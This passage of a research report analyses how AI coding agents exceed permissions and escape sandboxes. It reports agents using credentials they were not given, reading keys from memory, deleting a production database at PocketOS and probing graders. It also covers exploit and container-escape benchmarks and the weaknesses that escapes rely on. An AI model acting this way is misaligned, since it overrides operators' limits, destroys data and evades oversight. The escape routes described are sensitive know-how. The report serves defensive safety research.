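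The skill was basic, though, and the models involved all had it. An early version of Opus 4.6 had enough of it in January. Of the three models in Anthropic's July disclosure, the oldest, Opus 4.7, had what the company considered the most serious impact. That comparison is rough, because Opus 4.7 had four runs while the others had one each, and it worked on a different exercise. Still, it doesn't suggest that the more capable models did more damage once they were online. Agents can also do harm without hacking, as the lab's agent did when it damaged its own registry with an installer.

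All the break-ins also happened in hacking exercises without the usual safeguards, where agents assigned to break into something picked the wrong target. Anthropic considers such behavior unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells Claude to attack anything. The two agents doing other kinds of work misused the machines they were already on, but neither attacked an outside organization. These incidents are therefore weak evidence about what a coding agent would do if it found an open connection while repairing a test suite overnight.

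The claim holds only in the narrower form described earlier, which excludes cases where the agent can reach a usable credential. It would also have to exclude cases where a person lets the agent in. The credential exception is large, since in three of Anthropic's four incidents the model got some of its access from a password or key that someone had left exposed or a machine had leaked.

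## Obtaining passwords, tokens and keys

A sandbox limits where an agent's code runs, but a valid credential lets that code act on machines outside the sandbox. Most services check that a token is valid and covers the request, but not who sent it. An agent with someone else's token therefore doesn't need to hack the receiving system, and its activity looks like the owner's. *Agent Authenticator* (2026), a proposal for tying agents' credentials to particular hardware, lists this lack of attribution as one of four weaknesses behind five incidents involving coding agents or developer credentials.

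The agent still needs a network path to a service that accepts the token. If the overnight agent finds a key to the company's build server, the proxy will block the connection, because only the package registry is on the allowlist. But if it finds a colleague's registry token that allows publishing, it can publish packages through the one connection it has.

### Five ways to get a credential

An agent can get excess access most easily, and without any hacking skill, when its operator gives it a token that allows more than the task needs. Agents often reach outside services through MCP servers, small connecting programs that follow a shared standard, the Model Context Protocol. *Agent Authenticator* cites an analysis of 5,205 of these servers, of which 88% required credentials. Fixed keys or personal tokens, which often work until someone cancels them, were used by 53%. Only 8.5% used OAuth,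 a standard that lets a user approve specific permissions for an outside program.

An agent can also find a credential in a file, database table or log, sometimes without looking for one. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (Chen, Zhang and Liu, 2026) identified 520 skills, which are add-on packages of instructions and code, that leaked credentials. Debug messages accounted for 73.5% of the vulnerabilities. Programmers often have a program print its keys while they test it, and agent frameworks feed whatever a program prints into the model's context.

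Searching public pages for leaked keys takes more initiative but little expertise. Many keys have a recognizable format, and free scanners can detect more than 800 types. Gemini used publicly exposed credentials in the Google incident.

An agent has more difficulty reading credentials from a machine it has broken into, or from other programs on its own machine. A program usually holds its keys in memory while it uses them. To read them, the agent has to know how an operating system separates programs, and it often needs more rights than it was given.

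The hardest way to obtain a credential is to forge one. Many services sign each token with a private key when they issue it, and later accept any token with a valid signature without checking it against a list. Anyone who steals the signing key can make tokens for any user, with any permissions and any expiry date. But a signing key is usually among an organization's best-protected secrets, and the thief also has to understand the token system well enough to imitate it.

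### How many keys are exposed, and for how long

In *Keys on Doormats* (2026), Demir, Vekaria and colleagues scanned about ten million web pages and found 1,748 working credentials on nearly 10,000 of them. They tested each credential with a harmless request to the service that issued it. They counted only types they could test safely, from 14 providers, so the real number is probably much higher. One credential gave access to the cloud systems of a bank that regulators class as important to the global financial system. The credentials had been public for 12 months on average. About half were gone within two weeks of the researchers warning the owners.

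Counts from GitHub are far larger but less certain. GitGuardian, which sells secret-detection tools, found 28.65 million new leaked secrets in public code in 2025, up from 23.8 million in 2024. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) cautions that these figures are a vendor's measurement, not a census. They depend on what the detectors recognize and how the company handles duplicates, and detecting a secret does not prove it ever worked.

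Many leaked keys keep working for years. According to GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl Report 2026* (2026), 64% of the secrets it had confirmed as valid in 2022 still worked four years later. Teams leave them in place because replacing a key can take down the systems that depend on it. Even an urgent replacement can be slow. KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reports that a contractor for CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, exposed cloud keys in a public GitHub repository, and that the keys still worked for 48 hours after the repository went offline.

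Agents have created a new place for keys to leak. In its blog post on the report, GitGuardian counts 24,008 secrets in public configuration files for MCP servers, 2,117 of them valid, and notes that popular setup guides often recommend putting keys in those files. But an agent in a tight sandbox can't search GitHub. It would first find keys on the machine where it works, which none of these counts covers.

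### Agents that used keys they were not given

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes two cases that occurred while staff were using pre-release versions of the model. In one, a user asked the model to open a pull request (a proposed code change) on GitHub, but the model was not logged in. It searched for a token, found one that another user had misplaced on an internal system, and used it, aware that it belonged to someone else. In the other, the model needed to search the company's knowledge base but had no tool for doing so. It found a token for the messaging service Slack on its computer and used it to question a bot in a public channel from its user's account. Staff had deliberately given the model broad permissions on that computer, so it is less clear that it exceeded them in this case.

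During internal testing, a monitor that checked about 10% of the model's actions in Claude Code found occasional similar incidents. Anthropic gives no total for such cases.

The system card for Anthropic's next model, Claude Mythos Preview, reports that earlier versions used harder methods, searching for credentials through a low-level interface to running programs. In several cases they gained access to resources that Anthropic had deliberately withheld, including by reading keys for messaging, code storage and Anthropic's own models from computer memory. Anthropic saw a few dozen significant incidents of all kinds in internal use, nearly all with earlier versions. Attempts to get around restrictions, including searches for missing Slack or GitHub credentials, appeared in under 0.01% of single model responses, which could still mean almost a hundred per million.

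The most damaging case from everyday use happened at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms, on April 24, 2026, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. The company's founder, Crane, describes it in detail in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. Cursor, a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. It ran into a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. It needed a token to do this and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to manage web domains. The volume held the live database and its backups, and the deletion took nine seconds.

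Nobody had asked the agent to delete anything in any environment. When asked why it had done so, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment, but a model's explanation after the fact is weak evidence of what caused its behavior.

Abdelwahab gives Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The deletion request carried a valid token, so Railway's system treated it like any other automated request. Crane complains that Railway's tokens could not be limited to particular operations. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, but concedes that the process for creating a token did not make the choice obvious, and that this token had the widest access possible. Railway recovered the data and now delays such deletions by 48 hours.

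*Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) summarizes a related case that OpenAI reported. A user asked GPT-5.6 Sol to keep a job running. When it stalled, the model copied access tokens to a remote machine to restart the job.

Lim and Neo also measured how often models misuse credentials. They took 100 real coding sessions, cut each one off partway through, and had a second AI model continue it by playing the user and inventing the results of the agent's commands. The agent had to submit code, but the service rejected its credential, and a named colleague's valid one was in a nearby file. The three models tested, DeepSeek V4 Pro, GPT-5.6 Terra and Kimi K3, each misused the colleague's credential in 1 to 6 of the 100 sessions, DeepSeek most often. Each session ran for at most three further exchanges, so the figures may understate the rate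 for an agent that keeps trying for hours.

*When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database, what decides the damage?* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026) found a higher rate once agents had seen a credential. The researchers gave small open-weight models restricted database accounts and left an administrator's credential in one of the application's tables. Agents saw it in 106 of 4,032 trials and used it in 24 of those, mostly after the database had denied them a request. One model, Qwen3.5-9B, used it in 20 of the 70 trials in which it saw it. The researchers made this count after the experiment. Their planned test of the same behavior failed because no agent found the credential in the 288 trials of the one task designed for it. In 127 of those trials, agents guessed administrator logins, and the database rejected every guess.

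In nearly all of these cases the agent had first hit an obstacle, such as a missing login, a refusal or a stalled job. This matters for unattended runs because no one is present to log the agent in.

### Whether using a found key is hacking

Using a found credential can be called hacking because security teams have always called it that. Demir and colleagues recount that in 2016 attackers found a cloud key in code posted on GitHub and used it to reach data on 57 million Uber users. The fact that the key worked doesn't excuse them. An agent also has to recognize a key, work out which service accepts it and know what it permits. The database experiment suggests that this kind of knowledge matters. The credential was present throughout, but agents saw it in fewer than 3% of trials, and an agent that knew where applications usually keep their secrets would probably have found it more often.

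Mythos Preview also supports this side. In Anthropic's tests of its inclinations, every version rated as less risky than Opus 4.6, and Anthropic attributed the remaining danger mainly to greater capability and the new uses it allows. A model that misbehaves less often can still obtain keys that its predecessor lacked the skill to read.

The case against a role for hacking skill is that an agent needs no more skill to use a key it finds than to use its own. The PocketOS agent sent the kind of request that deployment scripts send every day. Opus 4.6 had identified the GitHub token as someone else's, so more knowledge of security would not have stopped it. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) treats respect for scope as separate from capability and points out that an agent can destroy a company's credentials and still get full marks on a coding test, because the test checks only whether the task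 was done. The models in the database experiment were also small, mostly with 4 to 12 billion parameters, and could not even guess an administrator's login.

Obtaining a key and using it are better classified separately. Any competent coding agent can use a key once it has one. Finding a key in a nearby file takes no hacking skill either, but reading one from another program's memory or forging one does.

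If using a found key counts as hacking, hacking skill was necessary at PocketOS and in the GitHub case, but every current coding agent has that skill, so it can't explain why one agent exceeds its permissions and another doesn't. If it doesn't count, both cases are further counterexamples to the claim that no agent exceeds its permissions without hacking. The choice of definition makes little difference to the claim about growing hacking skill, because agents already use keys well and more skill would mainly help them find keys that nobody left in plain view.

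### What short-lived, narrow tokens change

Operators can issue tokens that expire within minutes or hours and permit only what one task needs. How much this helps depends on how the agent gets the credential.

| How the agent gets it | Effect of a short lifetime | Effect of a narrow scope |
|---|---|---|
| The operator gives it | Ends access soon after the task | Removes the excess access |
| It finds one in a file or log | Makes old keys useless, but not fresh ones | Limits the agent to the key's original purpose |
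| It searches public pages | Makes most leaked keys useless before anyone finds them | Limits the damage from the rest |
| It reads one from a running program | Little, since the agent can read the replacement too | Limits the agent to what that program may do |
| It forges one | None, since the forger sets the expiry date | None, since the forger sets the permissions |

At PocketOS, limiting either the token's scope or its lifetime would probably have prevented the deletion. A token that could only manage domains could not have deleted a volume, and one that lasted only an hour would most likely have expired before the agent found it.

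Expiry works only if the receiving service enforces it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) proposes a test in which a user cancels a task after 45 minutes and the agent tries to query a database five minutes later with a saved credential. A service that checked the token only at the start of the session would allow the query.

An agent with a narrower token is also refused access more often, and when agents used someone else's key, they had usually been refused access first. Mythos Preview's attempts to get around restrictions were most common when it lacked the access its task required or when something was broken. An operator who narrows an agent's token but leaves a broad one in a nearby file may therefore make the agent more likely to exceed its permissions. Keeping the real key outside the sandbox, as the proxy in the cloud version of Claude Code does, avoids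 this risk for the keys it covers.

Companies have been slow to replace long-lived credentials. SecurityBrief New Zealand, a trade publication, reports GitGuardian's estimate that these credentials account for about 60% of policy violations. In a company that does replace them and removes any left behind, an agent would have to take a live key from a running program or steal a signing key. Both usually require more rights than the agent starts with, and it would normally need a flaw in the surrounding software to gain them.

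## Finding software flaws and turning them into exploits

To escape through a flaw in the software around it, an agent has to notice the flaw, trigger it, build an exploit that works reliably, and gain access rights it can use. Many tests of hacking skill cover only one or two of these stages, so a model can score close to 100% on such a test without being able to escape.

### From a flaw to a usable right

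Suppose the overnight agent's proxy copies the name of the requested server into a fixed-size block of memory without checking that the name fits. An agent that reads the proxy's source code may notice the missing check. It can't yet be sure that this is an exploitable flaw, because another part of the program may already reject long names.

The agent triggers the flaw by sending a name that is too long, and the proxy crashes. The crash proves that the flaw is real and that the agent can reach it. But a crashed proxy forwards no traffic, so the agent has less network access than before.

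Building an exploit is usually much harder than finding the flaw. The surplus characters overwrite whatever sits next to the block in memory, and the agent has to choose them so that the proxy keeps running and carries out the agent's instructions. Operating systems make this difficult by loading programs at random addresses, so an attacker does not know where anything is. The agent may need separate techniques, which security researchers call primitives, to learn an address, write to a chosen place in memory, and make the proxy run the agent's code. An exploit is reliable if it still works after the proxy restarts and its memory is arranged differently.

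An agent that takes over a program gains whatever access that program has. The proxy can connect to the whole internet, so code running inside it can too. A flaw in an image converter inside the sandbox would not help the agent get out, because the converter has no more access than the agent.

Some flaws can be exploited without most of this work. Lee and Brumley (2026) point out in *ExploitBench* that exploiting a web application is essentially a single step, in which the attacker either gets the data or doesn't. A Claude model used a flaw of this kind, an SQL injection, against an outside company. Benchmarks built on memory flaws therefore test a harder skill than those break-ins required.

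A model can also be good at finding flaws and mediocre at exploiting them. In July, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 had improved at identifying flaws but was substantially behind Mythos 5 at exploiting them. In September, it reported a test on version 147 of the Firefox browser, with 250 trials per model. Mythos 5.1 produced a full exploit in 245 trials, Mythos 5 in 221 and Opus 5 in 131. But Opus 5 earned at least half credit in 87.2% of its trials and Mythos 5 in 90.0%, so a test that stopped at half credit would have rated them nearly equal.

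### Which stage each benchmark measures

AI developers have mostly used public benchmarks to report their models' hacking skill, and these benchmarks stop at different stages. *Cybench* (2024) has 40 capture-the-flag tasks from four competitions. *CyberGym* (2025) uses 1,507 real flaws from 188 software projects. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) has 898 tasks built from real flaws, and the agent must exploit the flaw instead of just triggering it. ExploitBench has only 41 flaws, but it records how far the agent gets with each one.

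| Benchmark | What the agent starts with | What counts as success | Stage it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | A small system with a planted flaw | Retrieving the flag | Every stage, on an artificial target |
| CyberGym | Real source code and a description of the flaw | An input that triggers the flaw | Triggering |
| ExploitGym | Real source code, a description and an input that already triggers the flaw | Retrieving a flag by running unauthorized code | Exploiting |
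| ExploitBench | Real source code, a description and the published fix | Up to 16 separate abilities | Triggering and exploiting, step by step |

ExploitGym has 520 tasks on ordinary programs and code libraries, 185 on V8 (the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser), and 193 on the Linux kernel. The agent can practice on its own copy of the program before attacking a second copy in a separate container, where the flag is kept. Reaching the flag counts as a success only if the agent exploited the intended flaw, so an AI judge reads a record of the attempt to check which flaw it used.

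In many of these tasks, the target contains a small helper program that runs with administrator rights and prints the flag. Once an agent can run its own code on the target, it only has to call the helper to complete the last stage. A real proxy or package server would have no such helper. In the kernel tasks, however, the agent has to gain higher rights on the machine before it can read the flag.

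Lee and Brumley chose V8 for all 41 of their tasks because it is one of the hardest targets in common use. Google pays $10,000 to the first person who submits a working exploit for a V8 flaw, even after publishing the fix. V8's own sandbox confines a damaged program to one region of memory, and the benchmark leaves it on along with the other standard defenses. Automated checks test each ability three times with memory arranged differently each time, so an exploit that relies on a memorized address fails.

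Their May 2026 results show how far each model got. Each number is how many of the 41 flaws the model took to at least that stage in the best of three runs.

| Ability | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the flawed code | 41 | 41 | 41 |
| Trigger the flaw | 37 | 27 | 24 |
| Control memory inside V8's sandbox | 35 | 13 | 12 |
| Locate, read or write memory outside it | 21 | 2 | 0 |
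| Redirect the program | 18 | 1 | 0 |
| Run code of the model's choice | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos Preview was moderately ahead of the other two models at causing crashes, but it achieved code execution in 18 cases and they did so in none. The other models usually had turns left when they stopped, and Lee and Brumley conclude that they lacked the reasoning the later steps require. In one case, Mythos Preview completed an exploit by a route that Lee and another experienced exploit writer had privately considered and rejected as too complex to work reliably.

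### How far the scores have risen

Cybench splits its tasks into subtasks to get more informative results, because the full tasks were too hard for the agents of 2024. By April 2026, the benchmark had become too easy. *Section 3*, a summary of an Anthropic system card from that month, reports that Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview solved every task in a 35-task subset on the first try. The slightly older Opus 4.5 had solved 89%.

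CyberGym did not stay useful much longer. Lee and Brumley report a top score of about 20% in its original paper, with roughly 100 steps and $2 of computing per attempt. Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark* reports 85.6% for GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version for vetted security professionals, 83.8% for Mythos 5 and 81.8% for the ordinary GPT-5.5. Anthropic had dropped the benchmark by September because models scored too close to the maximum. According to the research group Epoch AI, near-maximum scores on the older tests had hidden how much better Mythos Preview was than GPT-5.5 at developing exploits.

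The best result on ExploitBench rose from 18 of 41 flaws in May to a perfect score in September, which OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports for GPT-6 Astra. The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new Astra model can code better* gives 78.5% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and notes that OpenAI ran these tests without its production safeguards. No whole number of flaws out of 41 gives 78.5%, so OpenAI probably averaged several runs or gave partial credit. Its scores below 100% may therefore not be comparable with those from May.

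OpenAI was also concerned that Astra's training data might have included solutions to the public flaws, a problem known as contamination. It built a new version of the test from 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed between June and August, after Astra's April 30 knowledge cutoff. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 39.0% on that version. The drop from 100% looks like strong evidence of contamination, but the newer flaws may also have been harder to exploit. During the new test, Astra also found and exploited two zero-days, which it could not have learned from published solutions.

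ExploitGym has proved more durable. In the first results, from May, Mythos Preview exploited 157 of the 898 flaws (17%), GPT-5.5 exploited 120 and GPT-5.4 exploited 54. No other model exploited more than 15. noze reports a score of 42.4% for GPT-6 Astra in September. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), reports that Mythos 5.2 exploited 341 of 869 (39%) in November, on a slightly smaller set of tasks that Anthropic uses. The best score more than doubled in about four months, although the runs may have differed in time limits and other settings.

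Test results for the newest OpenAI model's hacking skill are mixed. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz interprets OpenAI's tests as showing a moderate gain over GPT-6 Astra. Of two outside testers, AISI placed the new model at the frontier, but Irregular's results showed no improvement.

### Time, money and safeguards

In its first tests, ExploitBench (Lee and Brumley) allowed 300 turns, each consisting of one round of reasoning and one tool call, because a limit on money or time would have penalized models with expensive or slow providers. Mythos Preview cost an average of $204 per attempt and GPT-5.5 cost $51. ExploitGym (Wang and colleagues) allowed two hours per task in its first tests, and neither benchmark set a fixed token budget.

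The time limit matters a great deal for unattended runs. When Wang and colleagues extended it to six hours for two models, Opus 4.6 completed about 15 exploits and made almost no progress after the first 30 minutes. Mythos Preview was still completing new exploits well after two hours, with no clear sign of leveling off. A two-hour test therefore understates what a strong model can do in a day.

AISI got similar results with much larger token budgets. TechRadar's *Claude Mythos turns years of security research into 20-hour AI exploits* reports that AISI allowed 100 million tokens per attempt at a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts, and none of the models AISI tested showed diminishing returns as the budget grew.

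Wang and colleagues switched off the developers' misuse filters to measure what the models could do. When they turned OpenAI's default filters back on for GPT-5.5, with the ordinary prompt, the filters stopped every exploit attempt, 88.2% of them before the agent had made any tool calls. OpenAI's public version of Astra also refuses to write working demonstrations of exploits. The published scores therefore apply to models used by their developers or approved customers, and overstate what other customers' coding agents could do if openly asked for an exploit. The filter test did not cover agents that start looking for a flaw halfway through a routine repair job without being asked for an exploit.

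### What the scores leave out

CyberGym, ExploitGym and ExploitBench all give the agent a specific flaw to work on. The overnight agent would first have to find a flaw in its own proxy without that help. A later benchmark, *CyberGym-E2E* (2026), removes some of this help. In its 920 tasks, the agent has to find the flaw, trigger it and write a fix, but it does not have to build an exploit that runs code.

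ExploitGym's first results contain some evidence of agents finding flaws for themselves. Mythos Preview captured 226 flags, but 69 did not count because it had used a different flaw from the intended one. GPT-5.5 captured 210, of which 90 did not count for the same reason. Usually the agent had found a more powerful flaw nearby while studying the one it was given. In rarer cases it decided that the given flaw was unusable and searched the program for others. An agent trying to get out of a sandbox could use any flaw that worked, so flags captured are a better guide here than official successes. Mythos Preview captured flags on 25% of the tasks, compared with an official success rate of 17%, and GPT-5.5 captured them on 23%. However, some of these flaws may have been easy to find because the programs were old versions with published weaknesses.

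Standard defenses greatly reduce how often models succeed. ExploitGym's main results come from targets with these protections switched off, including random memory addresses and V8's sandbox. Wang and colleagues reran the successful tasks with the protections on. Mythos Preview still succeeded on 45 of its 157 tasks, GPT-5.5 on 21 of 120, and GPT-5.4 on 3 of 54. No other model succeeded on any. As a share of all 898 tasks, Mythos Preview's success rate fell from 17% to 5%.

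These protections are built into software, and no defender was watching the targets or responding to the attacks. In ExploitGym, an agent that crashes its target can have it reset and try again. The overnight agent's first failed attempt might crash the company's proxy, which could alert someone or leave the agent with no connection. According to TechRadar, Anthropic's Firefox tests of Mythos Preview ran without the browser's process sandbox, so an agent could succeed in the test with an exploit that would leave a real attacker confined inside the browser.

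Some ExploitGym tasks may be impossible, because not every flaw can become an exploit and Wang and colleagues do not have a known solution for every task. This makes a score given as a percentage of all tasks hard to interpret. Across all the runs, including the longer ones, the models together exploited 239 flaws, while the best single model exploited 157 in two hours. OpenAI later counted 198 unsolved tasks, which suggests that most of the others are solvable in some way. A score of 40% could therefore mean that a model solved about half of the solvable tasks.

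Automated checking has its own weaknesses. An agent may look for a way to satisfy the checker without doing the task. Lee and Brumley audited 615 ExploitBench runs and flagged 19 cases in which agents had tried to inspect the grading system or gain administrator rights. The environment blocked all of these attempts. ExploitGym uses an AI judge to decide which flaw an exploit used. In a check of 58 cases, one judge agreed with human experts on all of them and another on 56. In Anthropic's September tests, though, each model judged its own exploits.

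### Flaws in software that people use

Models have found many flaws outside benchmarks. TechRadar reports that Mythos Preview found thousands of serious flaws, with some in each of the major browsers and operating systems. One of them had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Work on CyberGym uncovered 34 zero-days. In Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Mozilla engineer Brian Grinstead says that Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled the results of Mythos 5.1 in scans of Firefox, even though earlier rounds had left fewer and subtler flaws to find.

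In expert-led tests, Astra also exploited hardened software. It combined previously unknown flaws in a browser into an exploit that escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer when someone opened a file. This is one reason OpenAI rated Astra as its first model with a "critical" level of hacking skill.

The number of known flaws has grown very quickly. In *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*, the technology site Clubic reported in November that the 2026 count had passed 100,000. The security firm VulnCheck, which credits most of the increase to AI, found that attackers had exploited about 1.4% of them, or roughly 1,400, which is about the same share as before. If the share stayed constant while the total more than doubled, the number of exploited flaws also more than doubled.

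The 1.4% is not the chance that a flaw is exploitable, because criminals can choose among thousands of flaws and many victims and have no reason to exploit most of them. An agent behind one particular proxy doesn't have that choice, so it might spend hours on an obscure flaw that no criminal would find worth the effort.

Repairs are lagging behind discovery. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws that AI has found, which VulnCheck reviewed critically. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, which puts the fixed share at about 4%. Some maintainers may have made repairs that the ledger doesn't yet show, and recent reports take time to resolve, but bookkeeping delays are unlikely to explain most of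 such a large gap.

### Why unfixed flaws matter to an agent looking for a way out

An operator can protect a sandbox against a known flaw by installing the fix. While a reported flaw is still in a maintainer's queue, there is no fix to install, and the operator usually doesn't know the flaw exists. The company running the overnight agent could keep its proxy fully up to date and still be exposed.

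The agent wouldn't know about the private report either, but it might find the same flaw independently. In Anthropic's test, Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 previously published flaws, and Opus 5.5 rediscovered 81.3% with its safeguards off. An agent would probably find a smaller share of unpublished flaws, since a model may have read about some of the published ones in training. Still, the results suggest that a model can often find a flaw that another model of similar skill has found.

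Publishing a fix creates a different danger for anyone slow to install it. The code change shows where the flaw was, and agents in ExploitBench get the same help. TechRadar cites an estimate from the Zero Day Clock project that the time from disclosure to a working exploit fell from 2.3 years in 2018 to about 20 hours in 2026. An agent that starts work on Friday evening could therefore still be running when it becomes feasible to exploit a flaw whose fix was published that day. The agent would also need to learn about the fix, perhaps from a package registry it is allowed to use.

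Few of the flaws in a backlog would be useful to any one agent. Of the 4,866 in Anthropic's ledger, the overnight agent could use only those in software between it and the web, such as the proxy, the container software and the operating system's kernel. A flaw in a video library would matter only if a program with more access than the agent used that library on files the agent could supply. In the route model, a larger backlog makes an exploitable route more likely, but the size of the increase depends on how much software the agent can reach. A company can reduce the risk by removing services the agent doesn't need, without waiting for maintainers to fix the flaws.

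### How dependable the skill is

On a prepared target, the best models can now be expected to turn a known flaw into a working exploit, though their success rate varies widely with the target. Mythos 5.1 succeeded in 98% of Firefox trials, and GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on the public V8 flaws but 39% on the recent ones. On ExploitGym, which covers a wider range of software, the success rate is about 40%. A single success rate for a model, like the 10% in the route model, does not capture most of this variation.

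Mythos Preview fully exploited 18 flaws in ExploitBench, with a median of two successes in three runs per flaw. An agent that fails once on such a flaw has a good chance of succeeding on another try, as long as the failure doesn't permanently crash the target or attract attention. Its odds also depend on whether it can rehearse the attack. Both benchmarks supply the exact version of the program under attack, and Lee and Brumley explicitly leave out whether an exploit would work on an unknown version. The overnight agent could download the source code of a common open-source proxy, but it might have to guess the company's version and settings.

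The benchmark scores are therefore most informative about an agent that already has a suitable flaw and a copy of the target. Such an agent, if it runs on a late-2026 model, has a chance of success well above the 10% in the route model, at least on many targets. Neither ExploitBench nor ExploitGym measures the chance that the agent finds such a flaw in the few programs that confine it.

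## Breaking out of a container and gaining administrator rights

Some tests confine the agent and leave it to find the weakness itself, as the overnight agent would have to do in its own container.

### What keeps a process inside a container

A program in a container is an ordinary process on the host computer, restricted by the host's kernel. Namespaces let the program see only its container's processes, files and network connections. Control groups limit how much memory and processor time it can use. Linux divides the administrator's power into dozens of separate rights, called capabilities, and a container normally gets only some of them, so root inside a container can do much less than root on the host. A filter can also block some system calls, which are requests for the kernel to do things such as open a file or send data.

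Every container on the machine sends its system calls to the one kernel that enforces all these rules, so a single flaw in that kernel can undo them all. A virtual machine has its own kernel, and an agent that takes over that kernel still controls only the virtual machine. To reach the host, the agent needs a flaw in the virtual machine monitor, the program that imitates the hardware, or in the parts of the host's kernel that support the monitor. *SideKernel* (2026), a sandbox for coding agents on Apple computers, uses a microVM, a stripped-down virtual machine with fewer parts to attack. Amazon runs some of its cloud services in microVMs under a monitor called Firecracker.

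gVisor is a compromise between the two. It is a substitute kernel that runs as an ordinary program and handles the container's system calls, which keeps the agent away from the host's real kernel. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes a setup for healthcare agents, reports that gVisor slowed sequential file reads by 20 to 40%. That hardly affected the agents, because they spent most of their time waiting for the model to respond.

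Many agents have neither protection. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) notes that large AI providers typically use microVMs or gVisor, but much open-source agent software uses plain Docker containers because they are fast and compatible. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre advises using at least a virtual machine, with a container inside it.

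### Four kinds of weakness

Misconfiguration is the simplest way for a container to fail. Developers sometimes give a container access to Docker's control channel so that code inside it can start other containers. Without exploiting a software bug, an agent with that access can have Docker start a new container with the host's whole disk attached.

A container has excess privilege when it has a capability it doesn't need. For example, a container that can load new code into the kernel effectively controls the host.

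Kernel flaws are bugs in the kernel, which all the containers share. Two famous ones, Dirty COW (2016) and Dirty Pipe (2022), let an ordinary program change files it should only be able to read.

Runtime and orchestration flaws are bugs in the software that starts containers, or in systems such as Kubernetes that manage large groups of containers. In one 2024 case, the runtime left open a path that a program in the container could use to reach the host's files.

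An operator can fix misconfiguration and excess privilege by changing settings, but flaws in the kernel, runtime or orchestration software need a patch that somebody has to write and the operator has to install.

### SandboxEscapeBench

Marchand and colleagues, most of whom work at AISI, released SandboxEscapeBench in March 2026 to measure how well models exploit these weaknesses. A model that escapes its container during such a test could gain access to the tester's computer, so the researchers put each container inside a virtual machine and hid the flag in the virtual machine's files. An agent that escapes the container can read the flag but is still confined to the virtual machine.

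The outer layer has no known weaknesses. In each of the 18 scenarios, the researchers planted a known weakness in the inner layer and confirmed that a working exploit for it existed. The agent is told to escape, but it isn't told which weakness is present. It has a command line, an internet connection and, in most scenarios, root rights inside the container. Nobody monitors it or tries to stop it.

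Security experts rated each scenario's difficulty from 1 to 5. The last column shows how often the two best models in the original tests escaped.

| Difficulty | Scenarios | Expert's estimated time | Typical weakness | GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | Under 10 minutes | Exposed Docker control channel | Nearly always |
| 2 | 3 | 10 to 30 minutes | Excess privilege, overly broad Kubernetes rights | Nearly always |
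| 3 | 7 | 30 minutes to 2 hours | Published kernel and runtime flaws | 40% |
| 4 | 2 | 30 minutes to 1 hour | Kubernetes flaws | Never |
| 5 | 3 | 1 to 2 hours | Complex kernel and orchestration flaws | Never |

Each of the nine original models had five attempts per scenario, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GPT-5 escaped in 50% of its attempts and Opus 4.5 in 49%. The rate was 18% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 and 16% for the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B.

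GPT-5.2 is newer than GPT-5 but scored only 27%. Marchand and colleagues suggest that changes in training may have reduced its skill, but their transcripts suggest that unwillingness also played a part. GPT-5.2 stopped before using up its tokens in 92% of its failed attempts, and about 46% of its transcripts contained language that looked like a refusal. Opus 4.5 never stopped early. A model can therefore score low on this benchmark because it won't keep trying, even though the prompt gave it permission.

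Each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. Many attempts cost about $1. The researchers also tried telling GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 which weakness was present. This helped both models a great deal with fewer than 100,000 tokens, which suggests that finding the weakness was the main obstacle early on. With larger budgets, the hint roughly doubled Opus 4.5's success rate on hard scenarios but made little difference to GPT-5's.

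Within two months, the researchers updated the paper with results for newer models, which had 100 million tokens per attempt, 40 times the original budget. Claude Mythos Preview escaped from all 18 scenarios at least once in five attempts. It failed 14 of its 90 attempts, a success rate of about 84%. Opus 4.5, released less than five months earlier, succeeded in 56% of attempts (49% in the paper's main results) with a much smaller budget. The paper compares that 56% with 100% for Mythos Preview, but the 100% is the share of scenarios it escaped at least once, not the share of attempts that succeeded. Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.5 each failed about a third of their attempts.

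In all 14 of Mythos Preview's failures, the sandbox had stopped responding because the agent broke it while trying to escape. The same happened in roughly half to two thirds of the other three models' failures. An agent that crashes the sandbox in the benchmark loses one attempt, but a crash during an unattended run would probably end the work, and the operator would only find out later.

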